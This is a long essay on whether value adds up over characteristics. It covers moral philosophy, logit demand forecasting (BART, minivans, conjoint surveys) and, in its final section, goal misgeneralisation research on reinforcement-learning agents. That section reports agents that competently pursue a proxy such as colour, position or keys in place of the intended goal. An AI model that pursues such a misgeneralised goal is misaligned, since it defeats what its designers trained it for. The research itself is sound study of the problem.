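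Analysts can test for additivity with gambles. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* defines independence as indifference between special pairs of gambles, and proves that utility is a sum over characteristics if this condition holds. In our example, one coin toss would give the person both a and b or neither, and another would give her a alone or b alone. Each gamble gives her each characteristic half the time, so she would be indifferent between them if her values were additive. Under the true function, the first gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the second 2.5. The test would reveal the interaction, but only because she would have to consider the combination missing from the record.

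### Organic unities and the additive fallacy

Philosophers have long doubted that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that some wholes, which he called "organic unities", differ in value from that sum. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) gives everyday examples. A football team of mediocre players who coordinate well may beat a team of brilliant individualists, and tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish.

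Moral philosophers often assume additivity without saying so, as Kagan (1988) complained in *The additive fallacy*. According to Brown, Kagan's target was the "contrast argument", which compares two cases that differ in only one respect. In James Rachels's well-known example, a man sets out to drown his young cousin. In one version he does so, and in the other he finds the cousin already drowning and stands by. He seems to behave equally badly in both. Rachels concludes that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight in itself, so it can't make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

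The comparison supports a general conclusion only if the difference contributes the same amount in every case, as it would in a sum. In the formula 2a + 3b − 6ab, a makes no difference when b is one third, so someone who tested only those cases might wrongly conclude that a never matters. Similarly, the difference between killing and letting die might not matter in the case of the two murderous cousins but still matter in a hospital. Kagan's criticism shows only that Rachels's pair of cases can't rule this out.

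Brown takes another example from the philosopher Graham Oddie. On a view often attributed to Kant, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. Brown gives the four possibilities illustrative values: 6 for a happy virtuous person, 4 for an unhappy virtuous one, 2 for an unhappy vicious one and 0 for a happy vicious one. Happiness adds 2 for a virtuous person and subtracts 2 for a vicious one, so no fixed value for happiness can produce these totals.

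### Adding a characteristic for the combination

Schwarz thinks such examples only show that we have left out something we care about. He dislikes listening to music while cycling because he can't focus on either, so he also cares about being able to focus. In Kant's case, the missing value is people getting what they deserve. If we give 4 points for virtue and 2 for getting what one deserves, we get exactly Brown's four numbers. On this analysis, happiness gets no points of its own and matters only because the virtuous deserve it, which may surprise someone who began by listing it among the things that matter.

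Schwarz wants to preserve separability, meaning that replacing one component of an outcome with another should always change the outcome's value in the same direction. When a replacement sometimes raises the value and sometimes lowers it, he says, we haven't yet identified all the components. He therefore treats additivity as a rule for describing what someone values, so no example could refute it. If nothing else works, we can treat each complete outcome as a single component with its own value.

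In 1966, Lancaster similarly assumed that goods in combination may have characteristics that differ from those they have separately. His example was a dinner party, which combines a meal with a social setting. It may offer nutritional, aesthetic and perhaps intellectual characteristics that a person wouldn't get from a meal and a gathering on separate occasions. In the version of his model with activities, the dinner party has its own column in the matrix B, which needn't be the sum of the columns for eating and socialising. The simpler version, z = Bx, excludes this possibility because it adds up the characteristics of the goods in a basket.

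Goods can therefore interact in two ways. Sometimes the combination produces a new characteristic, as when the dinner party produces good conversation. At other times the characteristics are as expected, but one is worth less in the presence of the other. An analyst might discover the first kind of interaction by measuring the combination, but for the second she has to learn how people value it. In both cases there can be many combinations to check, since even twenty goods form 190 pairs.

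The richer description replaces a new combination with a new characteristic, which doesn't help us predict. Let c stand for divided attention, which equals 1 when Schwarz cycles with music and 0 otherwise. The formula 2a + 3b − 6c is additive and gives the right value to every option, but c is zero throughout the record, just as ab was, so the record is equally consistent with a weight of −6, 0 or 10 for c.

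Sometimes the redescription does help. If Schwarz has also tried reading while watching television, and cooking while on the phone, he may know how much he dislikes dividing his attention. An analyst could estimate the weight of c from those experiences and predict that he won't enjoy music on his bike. But she would have to know in advance that music divides a cyclist's attention, and she couldn't learn that from records of people who never listened to music while cycling.

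Brown shows that additivity requires little if we are free to choose the parts. He works with propositions, and counts one as part of another if the other entails it, so "snow is white" is part of "snow is white and grass is green". He first rejects the simplest rule, on which the value of "X and Y" is always the value of X plus the value of Y. This rule counts any overlap between X and Y twice. Since "X and X" is the same proposition as X, the value of X would have to equal twice itself, so every proposition would have a value of zero.

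Brown can make any assignment of values to complete outcomes additive by dividing propositions into parts that don't overlap. Each of the smallest parts is a proposition that rules out just one complete outcome. In our example, the option with both characteristics entails "not neither", "not a alone" and "not b alone". If we value these parts at 4/3, −2/3 and −5/3, they add up to −1. If we value them at 10/3, 4/3 and 1/3, they add up to 5. Either set also gives the right totals for the other three options if we value the remaining part, "not both", at 7/3 in the first case and −5/3 in the second. So a person can hold that value is additive and still assign any value to the untested combination.

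Brown considers the objection that this is cheating, because he works out the values of the parts from those of the wholes, while a believer in additivity might say that the parts should explain the value of the whole. He replies that he isn't discussing that view, which he finds very implausible. But someone extending a ranking to a new option needs something close to it. She has to value the parts before she knows the value of the whole, so she can't use a division that can be made only afterwards.

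Brown argues that additivity does have real consequences when the parts can exist on their own. A painting may be good because its two halves contrast, although neither half contains any contrast. Since the painter could display one half alone, the value of each half matters, and we can't choose it just to make the two values add up to the value of the whole. The same is true of goods that a shopper can buy separately.

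Redescription can also undermine the theorem Schwarz uses to get from separability to addition. A commenter on his post points out that one of the theorem's technical assumptions may fail for a characteristic such as desert combined with happiness. If the happiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people, the possible values of this characteristic might form two separate clusters with nothing in between, whereas the theorem requires intermediate values to match other outcomes. Schwarz accepts that the assumption may fail but isn't sure this is a serious problem, since further possible outcomes might fill the gap.

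### How people value new combinations

People readily judge combinations they have never tried, and an experiment described by Zhang and Coppin helps show how. The experimenters made 13 new foods, including tea-flavoured jelly, pea mousse, beetroot custard, and a raspberry and avocado smoothie. The 19 volunteers in the main group saw the foods but didn't taste or smell them. In a brain scanner, they made 78 choices between pairs of the foods, knowing that they would have to eat their choice from one randomly selected trial. Afterwards, an auction measured how much they would pay for each food.

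The experimenters also used the scanner to test whether people imagine a new food by recalling its ingredients. When the same brain cells respond twice in quick succession, the second response tends to be weaker. So if imagining tea jelly involves the cells that represent tea, the response to tea jelly should be weaker just after someone imagines tea than just after they imagine an unrelated food, such as avocado. The experimenters found this pattern in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in valuation, and in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. In the medial prefrontal cortex, imagining one ingredient also weakened the response to the other ingredient of the same food.

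These effects faded over the hour of scanning, perhaps because volunteers no longer had to combine the ingredients mentally each time. They were weaker in a second group of 19 who had tasted each new food once, although in the medial prefrontal cortex the difference between the groups for new foods and their ingredients fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Volunteers who valued the new foods more also had a stronger link between the ingredients (a correlation of 0.47 in the medial prefrontal cortex and 0.58 in the hippocampus), but the strength of this link had almost no correlation with the values of the ingredients.

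The experiment is good evidence that people think about familiar ingredients when they value an unfamiliar mixture, but it isn't evidence that they add up the values of the ingredients or that their valuations are accurate. To test accuracy, the experimenters would have had to compare each person's valuations before and after tasting, but the people who tasted the foods were a separate group.

*Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2020) tests the weighted sum more directly, using paintings. Seven people in a laboratory rated 1,001 paintings on a four-point scale, and another 1,359 people rated about 60 each online. The paintings came from several genres, including Impressionism, Cubism and abstract art. Computer-vision software measured properties such as contrast and the size of the largest segment of an image. Thirteen people with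 experience of art judged whether each painting was abstract or concrete, still or dynamic, hot or cold, and positive or negative in emotional tone. The researchers used the laboratory ratings to select, from a longer list, 13 characteristics that helped predict how much people liked a painting.

The researchers then predicted each rating as a weighted sum of the 13 characteristics. For all seven laboratory participants, the predictions for paintings left out of the fitting were significantly better than chance. They were also better than chance when the weights came from other people, including the online participants. Weights fitted in the laboratory also predicted the online ratings, a stronger test because those ratings had played no part in choosing the characteristics. The model also predicted differences in liking within a genre, so its accuracy did not come only from preferences between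 genres, such as Impressionism over Cubism.

Predictions of one person's ratings from other people's weights varied considerably in accuracy. In *Computers predict people's tastes in art*, a Caltech news article about the published study, the neuroscientist John O'Doherty says the method left some individual preferences unexplained. He suggests these may depend on a painting's meaning or a person's past experiences.

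A sum of familiar characteristics can therefore be a useful guide to new paintings. But a sum can predict better than chance even when the characteristics interact. The test paintings also came from the same collection as those used to fit the weights, so most of them probably combined characteristics in ways similar to paintings people had already rated. The missing option in the 2a + 3b example is a harder test. The researchers could have imitated it by leaving out every painting that was, say, both abstract and hot, fitting the weights to the rest, and predicting how much people liked the ones left out.

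Iigaya and colleagues note that the characteristics their model adds up can themselves be nonlinear functions of the image, so some of the 13 may contain interactions. Whether a painting looks dynamic, for instance, may depend on how its lines and colours work together. The researchers also took a neural network that had learned to recognise objects in about a million photographs and trained it to predict the ratings. Zhang and Kreiman report in *Beauty is in the eye of the machine* that the network captured the 13 characteristics without being given them, and that its later layers, which represent more complex visual features, predicted liking better than its earlier ones. A sum of complex characteristics can therefore succeed where a sum of simple ones would fail, which is Schwarz's point about describing things more fully.

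Weights can also change from one type of object to another. *Item Features Interact With Item Category in Their Influence on Preferences* compares how simple visual properties affect people's preferences for fractal images, faces and snack foods. Participants preferred more saturated colours in faces, but not in fractals or snacks. They preferred higher hue values, towards the cooler end of the scale, in fractals, but not in faces or snacks. An analyst who learned the weight of saturation from faces would be wrong to use it for snacks, even though saturation is the same property in both.

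Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, note that the best summary of an experience would usually be the sum of its elements, but that people's judgments often imply an average instead. If someone rates two days of a holiday 9 out of 10 and a third day 6, the third day raises the total but lowers the average. In the example with a and b, averaging the two separate values would put the option with both at 2.5, between a alone and b alone, and would fit every judgment in the record as well as adding them does.

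## Estimating the weights and forecasting demand for new goods

One person's rankings are often not enough to determine the weights of characteristics, as with the woman and the four drinks. Economists who forecast demand usually have data on the choices of hundreds or thousands of people. At the same café and the same prices, some people order tea and others order coffee. The size of each group helps to determine the weights because it shows how far apart the drinks are in value for a typical customer.

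### From choices to weights

The economist Daniel McFadden worked out a practical way to use this information in the 1960s, and describes how he did so in McFadden (2002), *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*. His multinomial logit model splits the value that a person places on option i into two parts:

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ

Vᵢ is a weighted sum of the option's characteristics. The taste term εᵢ covers everything else that makes this particular person like or dislike the option, and each person chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose the taste terms are independent across people and options, and follow a distribution called type 1 extreme value, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Then the probability that someone chooses option i is

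Pᵢ = exp(Vᵢ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(Vₙ)]

where exp(V) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power V. An option with a higher score gets a larger share of the choices but never all of them.

Suppose 1,000 customers choose between coffee, tea and water, whose profiles are still (1,3), (3,1) and (2,0). Coffee gets 534 orders, tea 358 and water 108. Under the formula, the logarithm of the ratio between two drinks' shares equals the difference between their scores. The logarithm of 534/358 is 0.4, so coffee scores 0.4 more than tea, and 2(w₂ − w₁) = 0.4. By the same calculation, tea scores 1.2 more than water, so w₁ + w₂ = 1.2. Solving the two equations gives a weight of w₁ = 0.5 for quenching thirst and w₂ = 0.7 for waking up.

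To forecast demand for the new drink with profile (2,2), we calculate its score and add it to the formula:

| Drink | Score | Orders before | Predicted orders after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee (1,3) | 2.6 | 534 | 372 |
| New drink (2,2) | 2.4 | – | 304 |
| Tea (3,1) | 2.2 | 358 | 249 |
| Water (2,0) | 1.0 | 108 | 75 |

The new drink still scores halfway between coffee and tea, but we can now forecast how many people will order it. In real data, customers face different prices and have different incomes, and no set of weights reproduces every share exactly, so economists use the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. This method is called maximum likelihood.

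### Forecasting a railway

In the early 1970s, the San Francisco area was building an electric railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). City planners mostly used gravity models, which predict the number of trips between two districts from the districts' sizes and the travel time between them. McFadden thought these models were too coarse to predict the effects of rerouting a bus or opening a railway. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. He says this forecast rested loosely on gravity models and partly on "BART boosterism". He wanted to test whether a model of individual choices, fitted before the railway opened, could forecast better.

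His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, and again in 1975 when BART was running. The economist Kenneth Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, describes a model fitted to 771 workers from before the opening. Of these, 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car and 164 took the bus. Each minute of a bus journey lowered its score, by an amount that depended on how the passenger spent the minute:

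| One extra minute, over the round trip | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Walking | −0.069 |
| Waiting to change buses | −0.054 |
| Longer gap between buses at the first stop | −0.032 |
| Riding | −0.026 |

The model also included a constant for each way of travelling. The constant stands for the average effect of every characteristic the economists didn't list, such as comfort or the risk of crime.

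Nobody in the survey had taken BART, but the economists could calculate how long each worker would spend walking, waiting and riding if they did. They multiplied those times by the weights for buses. For example, if BART would save a bus passenger 20 minutes of riding but add 10 minutes of walking, its score would be 0.17 lower than the bus's. All else being equal, the worker would be 84% as likely to choose BART as the bus.

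The constants were harder to set, since no one could calculate the effect of characteristics missing from the list. The economists assumed that driving to a BART station was like driving to a bus stop, and that reaching BART on foot or by bus was like walking to a bus stop, so they used the constants for those bus journeys.

McFadden reports these results:

| Way of getting to work | Actual share | Predicted share | Error, in percentage points |
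|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% | +2.7 |
| Sharing a car | 21.7% | 22.9% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% | −4.1 |

The forecast for BART looks almost perfect, and far better than the official one, but McFadden admits that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, so they underestimated how much BART would depend on passengers arriving by car or bus. They also overestimated how many people would take the bus once BART was open.

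### The passengers who didn't walk

The success is less clear in Train's paper. The model had predicted that 7.5% of workers would walk to BART, about 48 people in a sample of roughly 635, but only four did. Train dropped those four people from the sample, removed walking to BART from the model's options, and recalculated the shares. All eight percentages in McFadden's comparison match this recalculation to one decimal place.

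| Way of reaching BART | Predicted, all options | Actual | Predicted, without walking | Actual, without walkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 7.53% | 0.63% | – | – |
| By bus | 0.82% | 0.94% | 1.05% | 0.95% |
| By car | 3.94% | 5.20% | 5.29% | 5.23% |
| Total | 12.29% | 6.77% | 6.34% | 6.18% |

With every option included, the model predicted that 12.3% of workers would use BART, which is closer to the official forecast of 15% than to the actual share of 6.8%. The 6.3% figure leaves out walkers, which the team had no reason to do until they saw how few there were. It shows that the model did well on the rest of the market, but it isn't what the model would have predicted for BART as a whole before the opening.

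The near-perfect match was also partly luck. Only about 39 people in the reduced sample used BART, so the margin of error on the actual share is about two percentage points either way. A forecast of 5% or 8% would have been consistent with the survey too.

Train looked for the cause of the error about walkers. People might have valued BART's characteristics differently from those of buses. A minute on BART might be less unpleasant than a minute on a bus because the carriages were more comfortable, and a minute's walk to BART might be more unpleasant than a minute's walk to a bus because car parks surrounded many stations. Train tested four such differences on data from after BART opened, and none was statistically significant.

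There was stronger evidence for another possibility, that BART had characteristics missing from the list. In a model fitted after the opening, the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower than the constant for walking to a bus, although the forecast had used the same constant for both. Something about walking to BART, other than the recorded times and costs, put people off, but we can't tell from the constant what it was.

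Bad data may explain why the model also predicted too many bus passengers. The team had derived the 1975 bus network from a computer simulation of the network planned for 1980. They deleted the bus lines that didn't exist yet but forgot to lengthen people's walks to the remaining ones. As a result, the average walk to a bus in their data was little more than half as long as in the earlier survey. Train considered both explanations tentative and was preparing to repeat the tests with walking times calculated by hand.

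### Red buses and blue buses

The formula has a fault that could also have inflated the forecast for BART. In a hypothetical town, half the commuters drive and half take red buses. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue and changes nothing else. Commuters don't care about the colour, so half of them should still drive, and the other half should split between red and blue buses.

The logit model instead predicts that a third of commuters will choose each of the car, the red bus and the blue bus. The blue bus has the same listed characteristics as the red bus, so it gets the same score. The car also has that score, because it and the red bus had equal shares before the blue bus was added. The predicted share of commuters taking a bus therefore rises from a half to two thirds, even though the two buses differ only in color.

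The error comes from the taste terms. Someone who dislikes buses will dislike both colours, but the model treats her taste for blue buses as unrelated to her taste for red ones. Adding the blue bus therefore gives every driver in the model another chance to find an option she likes. The model also keeps the ratio between the shares of any two options the same whatever else is available, a property called *independence from irrelevant alternatives*. In the café, coffee had about 1.5 times as many orders as tea both before and after the new drink arrived, because the new drink took 30% of each drink's customers. If the new drink were another brand of coffee, we would expect it to take a larger proportion of coffee's customers than of tea's.

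The same property makes forecasting easy. The BART team could add three new options to a model fitted without them, and Train says the forecast would have been impossible otherwise. But the model overestimated the use of public transport by 37%. To test whether the property had caused this error, Train fitted two models that don't have it, in which a commuter first chooses between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then chooses a particular kind of public transport. These models still overestimated the use of public transport, by 35% and 22%, so the red-bus problem may have contributed to the error but doesn't seem to have been the main cause.

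Economists can detect the problem when the set of available options changes. In *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products*, Petrin (2002) gives the example of a market with three cars that differ only in space. Two are roomy, one is small, and each has a third of the sales. In another year or region, one of the roomy cars isn't on sale. If the other roomy car has two thirds of that market, buyers who wanted space have chosen it instead, and an economist should treat the roomy cars as close substitutes. If the two remaining cars each have half the market, as the simple logit model predicts, there is no sign that buyers differ in how much they want space.

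### How much a new good is worth

Governments and economists also want to know how much better off a new good makes people, as in the dispute about cost-of-living indexes. They can use the logit model to estimate this too, but its taste terms can inflate the estimate.

Under the model, the average value of the best option is the logarithm of exp(V₁) + … + exp(Vₙ), plus a constant. In the town with the red bus, the car and the bus have the same score V, so the sum is 2exp(V). Adding the blue bus raises the sum to 3exp(V), which increases the average value by the logarithm of 3/2, or about 0.41. In Train's BART model, a cost equal to one minute's pay lowers an option's score by 0.0284. At that rate, adding the blue bus is worth about 14 minutes' pay a day to the average commuter, even though no one cares about the colour. Each doubling of the number of identical options would add about 24 minutes'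 pay, so the value would grow without limit.

Petrin studied this problem using the minivan. In the early 1970s, Ford had proposed a tall, boxy minivan with front-wheel drive and a low floor, but its managers worried it would take sales from their station wagons. Chrysler, which was in financial trouble, launched the Dodge Caravan in 1984 and sold 170,000 in the first year. Ford's managers were right about station wagons, whose sales fell from 950,000 in 1984 to 300,000 in 1991.

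In Petrin's simple logit estimates, the average minivan buyer gained the equivalent of $7,414 from the vehicle's existence, although it sold for only $8,722. The estimates also imply that a tenth of consumers would have paid more than $20,000 just to have the option of buying one. These figures are hard to believe because a family could have bought a station wagon instead.

Suppose a family chooses a minivan over a station wagon with similar characteristics and a similar price. A model that omits the reasons families like both attributes the choice to an unusually high taste term for the minivan. The family's taste term for the station wagon is independent of this and is probably ordinary, so the model implies that the family would lose a lot if forced to switch. In reality, the same liking for family cars would make the station wagon a good second choice.

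Petrin therefore added data on who bought what. A survey of American households gave the average family size of buyers of minivans, station wagons, sport-utility vehicles and full-size vans. He let a household's taste for these vehicles depend on its family size and include a component common to all four types. He required the model to reproduce the survey averages as well as total sales. The samples were small (120 minivans and 63 station wagons, for example), but they gave reasonably precise averages.

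The models without data on buyers gave much larger gains than the model with them. One of these models allowed people to differ in how they weighed characteristics but estimated those differences from total sales, and it still implied that several per cent of consumers were willing to pay more than $20,000. Petrin concludes that only the model with data on buyers avoids depending heavily on the taste terms. He still finds that minivans brought large benefits to consumers.

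Poor data on characteristics can inflate the gain in another way. Expensive cars often have advantages that are missing from the data, such as better handling. Buyers then seem to mind high prices less than they do, so the estimated weight on price is too close to zero. Economists divide by this weight to convert scores into dollars, so the error makes every improvement look more valuable. Petrin notes that the usual remedy is instrumental variables, which are factors that change a car's price without changing how attractive it is.

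Ackerberg and Rysman (2005), in *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete-Choice Models*, find that the problem extends beyond the simplest logit model. Their simulations of markets with known preferences show that several common models can give biased estimates of how buyers respond to prices and how much they gain from additional products. In an earlier version of the paper, *Unobservable Product Differentiation in Discrete Choice Models*, they trace the difficulty to the assumption that all products are equally distinct from each other. In reality, the space of possible products can "fill up", so the tenth brand of cereal is likely to resemble one of the first nine more closely than the second resembled the first. The bias can also affect policy conclusions. In their work on phone books, the best number of directories for a market was more than ten under one assumption about the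 taste terms and five under another.

Variety can also have value in itself. Someone who serves spinach on Monday and leeks on Tuesday may want both sets of nutrients, or may not want spinach twice. Wierenga (1984), in *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model*, asked 300 Dutch housewives to plan a week's vegetables on a fixed budget. His version of Lancaster's model adds a term for variety, with a weight that can differ between shoppers and is zero for those who don't care about variety. The logit model doesn't allow for this indifference, because each new option adds a new taste term whether or not anyone wants more variety.

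### Weights that change within months

Companies often need a forecast before any comparable product is on sale. In choice-based conjoint analysis, researchers show people invented products with different combinations of characteristics and ask which they would buy. From the answers, they estimate the weight of each characteristic and predict the market share of a product that doesn't exist yet. McFadden says that such hypothetical choices have greatly improved forecasts for innovative products since the 1970s, because they show how people perceive these products.

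The method assumes that the weights will not change before the product goes on sale. In *When do changes in consumer preferences make forecasts from choice-based conjoint models unreliable?*, Meeran, Jahanbin and colleagues (2017) tested this by giving the same 161 people the same kind of survey in March, June and September 2014. The survey covered mobile phones, laptops, televisions and fan heaters. For phones, participants saw eight sets of four and could choose one phone from each set or none.

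The weights for phones changed significantly within three months, and those for laptops within six. The weights on brands changed most. In March, the Apple brand multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a phone by about 2.2, compared with a generic brand. By September it multiplied them by 5.6. BlackBerry went from less attractive than a generic brand to about twice as attractive. The weight on having no camera hardly changed.

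The weights for televisions and fan heaters also changed significantly between March and June, but by September they no longer differed significantly from the March weights. This looks more like temporary variation than a lasting change in taste.

Meeran and colleagues then used each survey to forecast demand for real products on sale in January 2015. The choice of survey had a large effect on the forecasts for phones, a somewhat smaller effect for laptops, and the smallest for televisions and fan heaters. For phones and laptops, the March forecasts matched the September forecasts much less closely than the June forecasts did. The researchers recommend surveying people as close as possible to the launch and giving a range of forecasts instead of a single number.

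The study had no sales figures to compare with the forecasts. It treated the September survey as the truth, so it measures how much the forecasts disagree with each other, not how wrong they were. Some of the changes may also come from the survey itself. Participants may have got tired or become clearer about what they wanted as they answered more questions, and none had to buy the phones they chose. The results are still a problem for anyone relying on one survey, who can't tell whether an answer reflects a stable preference or a temporary one.

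### What the better forecasts had in common

The forecast for people who drove to BART was one of the best. The predicted share was 3.9% with all options included, or 5.3% without walkers, and the actual share was 5.2%. The journey was new, but commuters knew driving, waiting and riding from other journeys. The forecast for people who walked to BART used equally familiar characteristics but was twelve times too high. The difference in accuracy depended on whether the unlisted characteristics of the new journey resembled those of the bus journey that the economists had used as a model.

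How long a weight stays reliable also depends on the kind of characteristic. The BART forecast used weights from about three years earlier, mostly for time and money, which commuters had traded against each other every working day. The weight of a phone's brand can change within three months, perhaps because it depends on advertising and news about the company. A company forecasting demand for a new phone therefore has more reason to trust its estimated weight for battery life than the one for its brand.

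A model that forecasts sales well can also misestimate benefits, because benefits depend on how much buyers prefer the new option to their second choice, as well as on how many people rank it first. If two models predict the same minivan sales, but in only one of them buyers like station wagons nearly as much, that model will give a lower estimate of what the minivan was worth to them.

More flexible models don't remove these difficulties. Neural networks usually predict travel choices more accurately than the logit model, but they often make implausible predictions, such as that more people will choose an option when its price rises. Such errors may do little harm for familiar journeys, where the network has plenty of data, but they matter more for a new service at a new price.

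Forecasters can check some of their assumptions before a launch by pretending that a familiar option is new. Before BART opened, the team had data on people who drove to a bus stop. They could have fitted the model without these people, then predicted how many would drive to the bus by treating it like walking to the bus. In Train's estimates, the constant and the terms for cars and drivers lower the score of driving to the bus by about 1.2 for a household with two drivers and two cars. Ignoring them would have made driving to the bus look more than three times as attractive as it really was, relative to walking there. The team would then have learned, before BART opened, that the way people reach public transport can matter for reasons that travel times and costs don't capture.

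## How training decides which characteristics an AI agent pursues

An economist who studies shoppers lists characteristics and estimates a weight for each, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning comes with no such list. When its actions earn a reward, a training algorithm adjusts the numbers in its neural network to make those actions more likely. If the agent earns its reward by reaching a yellow line, this process doesn't specify whether the colour or the shape mattered, so researchers have to observe the agent's later behaviour to find out which it pursues.

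### One object, several characteristics

Suppose an agent scores an object by adding the value it gives to the object's colour and the value it gives to the shape. Training on yellow lines raises the sum of the values for "yellow" and "line". An agent that values "yellow" at 2 and "line" at 0 reaches yellow lines as reliably as one with values of 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. More mazes with yellow lines won't distinguish these agents, because the colour and shape always appear together. A maze that contains a yellow gem and a red line would reveal the difference, because the first agent goes to the gem, the second goes to the line, and the third has no preference.

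In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in mazes of many layouts. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. These trials excluded mazes where the red line blocked the way.

If the designers wanted the agent to collect lines, this is goal misgeneralisation: the agent competently pursues the wrong goal and earns little reward. An agent that gets stuck in a corner also earns little reward, but that is a failure of capability. To tell the two apart in a small grid, the researchers compared how well an agent's path fit two hypotheses, that it was heading for some square or following an arbitrary rule for moving. A path to the square where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and the path of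 an agent that got stuck had a 7% probability. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

Training can also lead an agent to pursue position rather than appearance. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. It might have learned to go right or to go to the wall, so they tested it with a wall that it could pass through. In all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, it kept going right. However, the agent's "critic", the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates beside the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different characteristics from the same training.

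The substitute doesn't have to match the reward perfectly. In another game, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained it with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

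Agents were much more likely to go for the coin in tests when its position was random in just 2% of training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level would go for it wherever it was placed. Such levels separate the coin from its usual position, as offering tea in a red cup separates the tea from its usual cup.

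### Colour channels and luck

The agent's preference for the yellow gem depended less on colour than it seemed to. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed that the agent saw a shrunken version of the maze, in which lines vanished about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects, simplified the maze, and trained more than 1,000 agents. Within each experiment, agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on.

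Most of the first 100 agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the way computers store images, with separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. They suggest that agents relying on the red channel went to the gem because a green line hardly shows up there, while agents relying on the green channel could detect both objects and preferred the line.

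The channel an agent relies on is arbitrary and can change when the agent is retrained with another seed. To test the explanation, the researchers compared each agent's choices between a green and a red line with its choices between the yellow gem and the red line. The choices between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in the choices between the gem and the red line. Other factors also influenced some agents' choices. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned to look for lines as well as to favour green.

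These networks could treat "yellow" as two characteristics, where a person would list it as one. A researcher who lists only colour and shape can therefore describe an agent's past choices correctly but mispredict what it will do when the line is green.

### A ranking of 24 objects

Brown and Young tested many more combinations. Their agents see an 8 × 8 maze as an image, earn a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and lose 0.1 for every other step. The goal is a cross, diamond, plus or ring in red, blue or black, which makes 12 possible objects. The researchers trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of every agent on a second goal, one copy for each of the eight red or black objects. That added 96 agents, for a total of 108 in the main analysis. Agents trained with a distractor, an object that earns nothing, bring the total to 298.

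The tests added green, which was never the colour of a goal, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent faced every pair in 100 mazes, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

To find out whether these choices were erratic, Brown and Young tested whether each agent acted as if it had one score for each object, with the probability of choosing A over B equal to

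1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

This is the logit formula with two options. It reduces 276 comparisons to 24 scores, so it can easily fail, for example if an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

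These agents therefore had something close to a ranking, even of objects unlike any they had been rewarded for reaching. But an object's score needn't be the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. Brown and Young measured the average gap between predicted and observed choices, with zero meaning a perfect prediction. Treating all outcomes as equally likely gave 0.368. The best-fitting set of 24 separate scores for each agent gave 0.092, and the best-fitting sums of colour and shape values gave 0.125. The sums thus achieved 88% of the improvement that separate scores did, with only ten numbers per agent, so colour and shape may interact a little, but not much.

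### Does colour or shape win?

In Brown and Young's experiments, shape tended to matter more than colour, but this depended on the training object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence of any training characteristic, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

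The two studies seem to disagree, since agents pursued colour in Langosco and colleagues' maze but usually pursued shape in Brown and Young's. The retest by Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggests several reasons. Lines often vanished from the image in Langosco and colleagues' study, whereas Brown and Young's agents saw every object at full resolution. Yellow and red share a channel, but Brown and Young's red, blue and green each have their own. The neural networks also differed. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time across the two mazes, so we can't say which explains the disagreement. Neither study shows that reinforcement learning favours colour or shape in general.

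### What remains of earlier goals

Brown and Young found that an agent's preferences from earlier training persist after it is trained on a new goal. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, which an agent trained only on the red cross did not have.

When the two goals shared a characteristic, training on the first also affected what the agent learned from the second. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Reversing the order could change the final preferences considerably, but it made little difference when the goals had no characteristic in common.

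Brown and Young built a model of this process, which they call *latent policy gradients*. It predicts an agent's choices from its training history without running the agent:

1. The model starts with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. A matrix S converts them into a value for each characteristic, and an object's score v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.
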